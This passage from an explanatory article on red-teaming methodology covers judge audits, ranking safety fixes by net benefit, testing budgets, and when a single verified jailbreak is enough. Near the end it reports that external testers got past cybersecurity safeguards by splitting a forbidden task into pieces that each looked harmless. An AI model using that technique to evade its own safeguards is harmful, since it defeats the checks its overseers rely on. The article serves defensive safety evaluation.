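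4. **Audit the judge there.** In each of the ten categories, people read every response that the judge flagged and 30 that it didn't. If the judge flags about 45 of the 150, that makes 75 responses to read, and the corrected rate has a standard error of about four points.
5. **Report tied groups.** Suppose two of the ten turn out to be mostly judge errors, with corrected rates near 10%, and the other eight range from 24% to 33%. The team reports two clearly high categories, eight tied for the remaining three places, and fifteen lower ones. It does not number the eight.
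6. **Choose by benefit, then confirm.** The team tries a draft fix in each tied category on 100 of the goals from step 3, and picks three. It then tests all five finished fixes on new goals, since high rates tend to fall on a retest even when a fix does nothing.

The draft fixes might give results like these for five of the eight tied categories, with 1,000 attempts a month in each.

| Category | Corrected rate | Severity | Share removed | Cost | Net benefit |
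|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 33% | 1 | 20% | 10 | 56 |
| Fraud | 31% | 1 | 60% | 30 | 156 |
| Malware | 28% | 2 | 40% | 20 | 204 |
| Harassment | 27% | 1 | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Privacy | 25% | 1 | 70% | 15 | 160 |

If the other three have lower benefits, the team fixes malware, privacy and fraud. Phishing has the highest attack success rate in this group but the lowest benefit.

The table also gives a reason to test draft fixes before measuring the rates more precisely. An error of four percentage points in the fraud rate would change the benefit of the fraud fix by 24, but if the fix removed 40% of successes instead of 60%, the benefit would fall by 62.

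The whole procedure takes 8,400 attempts, more than three times the original scan.

| Stage | Attempts | Responses people read |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 25 categories | 2,500 | none |
| Retest ten categories near the cutoff | 1,500 | about 750 |
| Try draft fixes in eight tied categories | 800 | none |
| Test five finished fixes, with 120 new goals each on the old and new versions | 1,200 | about 650 |
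| Send 400 harmless requests to the old version and each of the five fixed ones | 2,400 | refusals only |

Reading the attack responses takes about 23 hours at a minute each, far less time than building five fixes. People need to check responses from both the old and the new versions because a fix can change the judge's errors as well as the model's behavior. If a fix refuses no more than three of the 400 harmless requests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its refusal rate on such requests is below the 2% limit.

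If the team chooses several fixes for the same product, it should also test them together. The layered-safeguards study gives good reason to expect the combination to cause more refusals than the separate parts.

A smaller team can shrink every stage. With only 1,000 attempts, it could screen 25 categories with 20 goals each and use the remaining 500 attempts on the five categories nearest the cutoff. The screening rates would have standard errors of around ten points, so they would be precise enough to identify a category with a 70% success rate but not to rank the categories in the middle of the list.

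### When one verified failure is enough

Some security experts would skip most of this analysis and fix whatever a skilled attacker manages to break. This approach helps engineers because a verified failure comes with the exact prompt and response, so they can reproduce it and check whether a fix stops it.

A single reproduced finding can also be much stronger evidence about rare dangers than a clean result. Kaur considers whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If a red-teaming procedure would falsely report such an output 1% of the time, one reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds when the output is rare. Anthropic's draft scale similarly lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level for a single sufficiently dangerous output, even if the technique is unreliable.

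The failure does have to be real. SecurityWeek describes a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that Anthropic disputed. After examining the examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

External testing of Fable 5.1 shows how much checking candidate breaks can change their interpretation. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. One turned out to be permitted work, and six produced no working exploit. The other four led to a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The candidate breaks were 0.17% of the requests, but a defender could learn almost nothing from that rate. The transcripts were more useful because they showed that the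 testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked harmless.

Verified failures are less useful for common, milder harms. Almost any model will give some inappropriate answer if enough people try, so after a few days of red teaming the team could have a verified failure in all 25 categories and still not know which five to fix. The team needs rates for those harms, even rough ones. It should first fix any verified failure in the severe categories named in step 1, and it can rank the rest by expected benefit.
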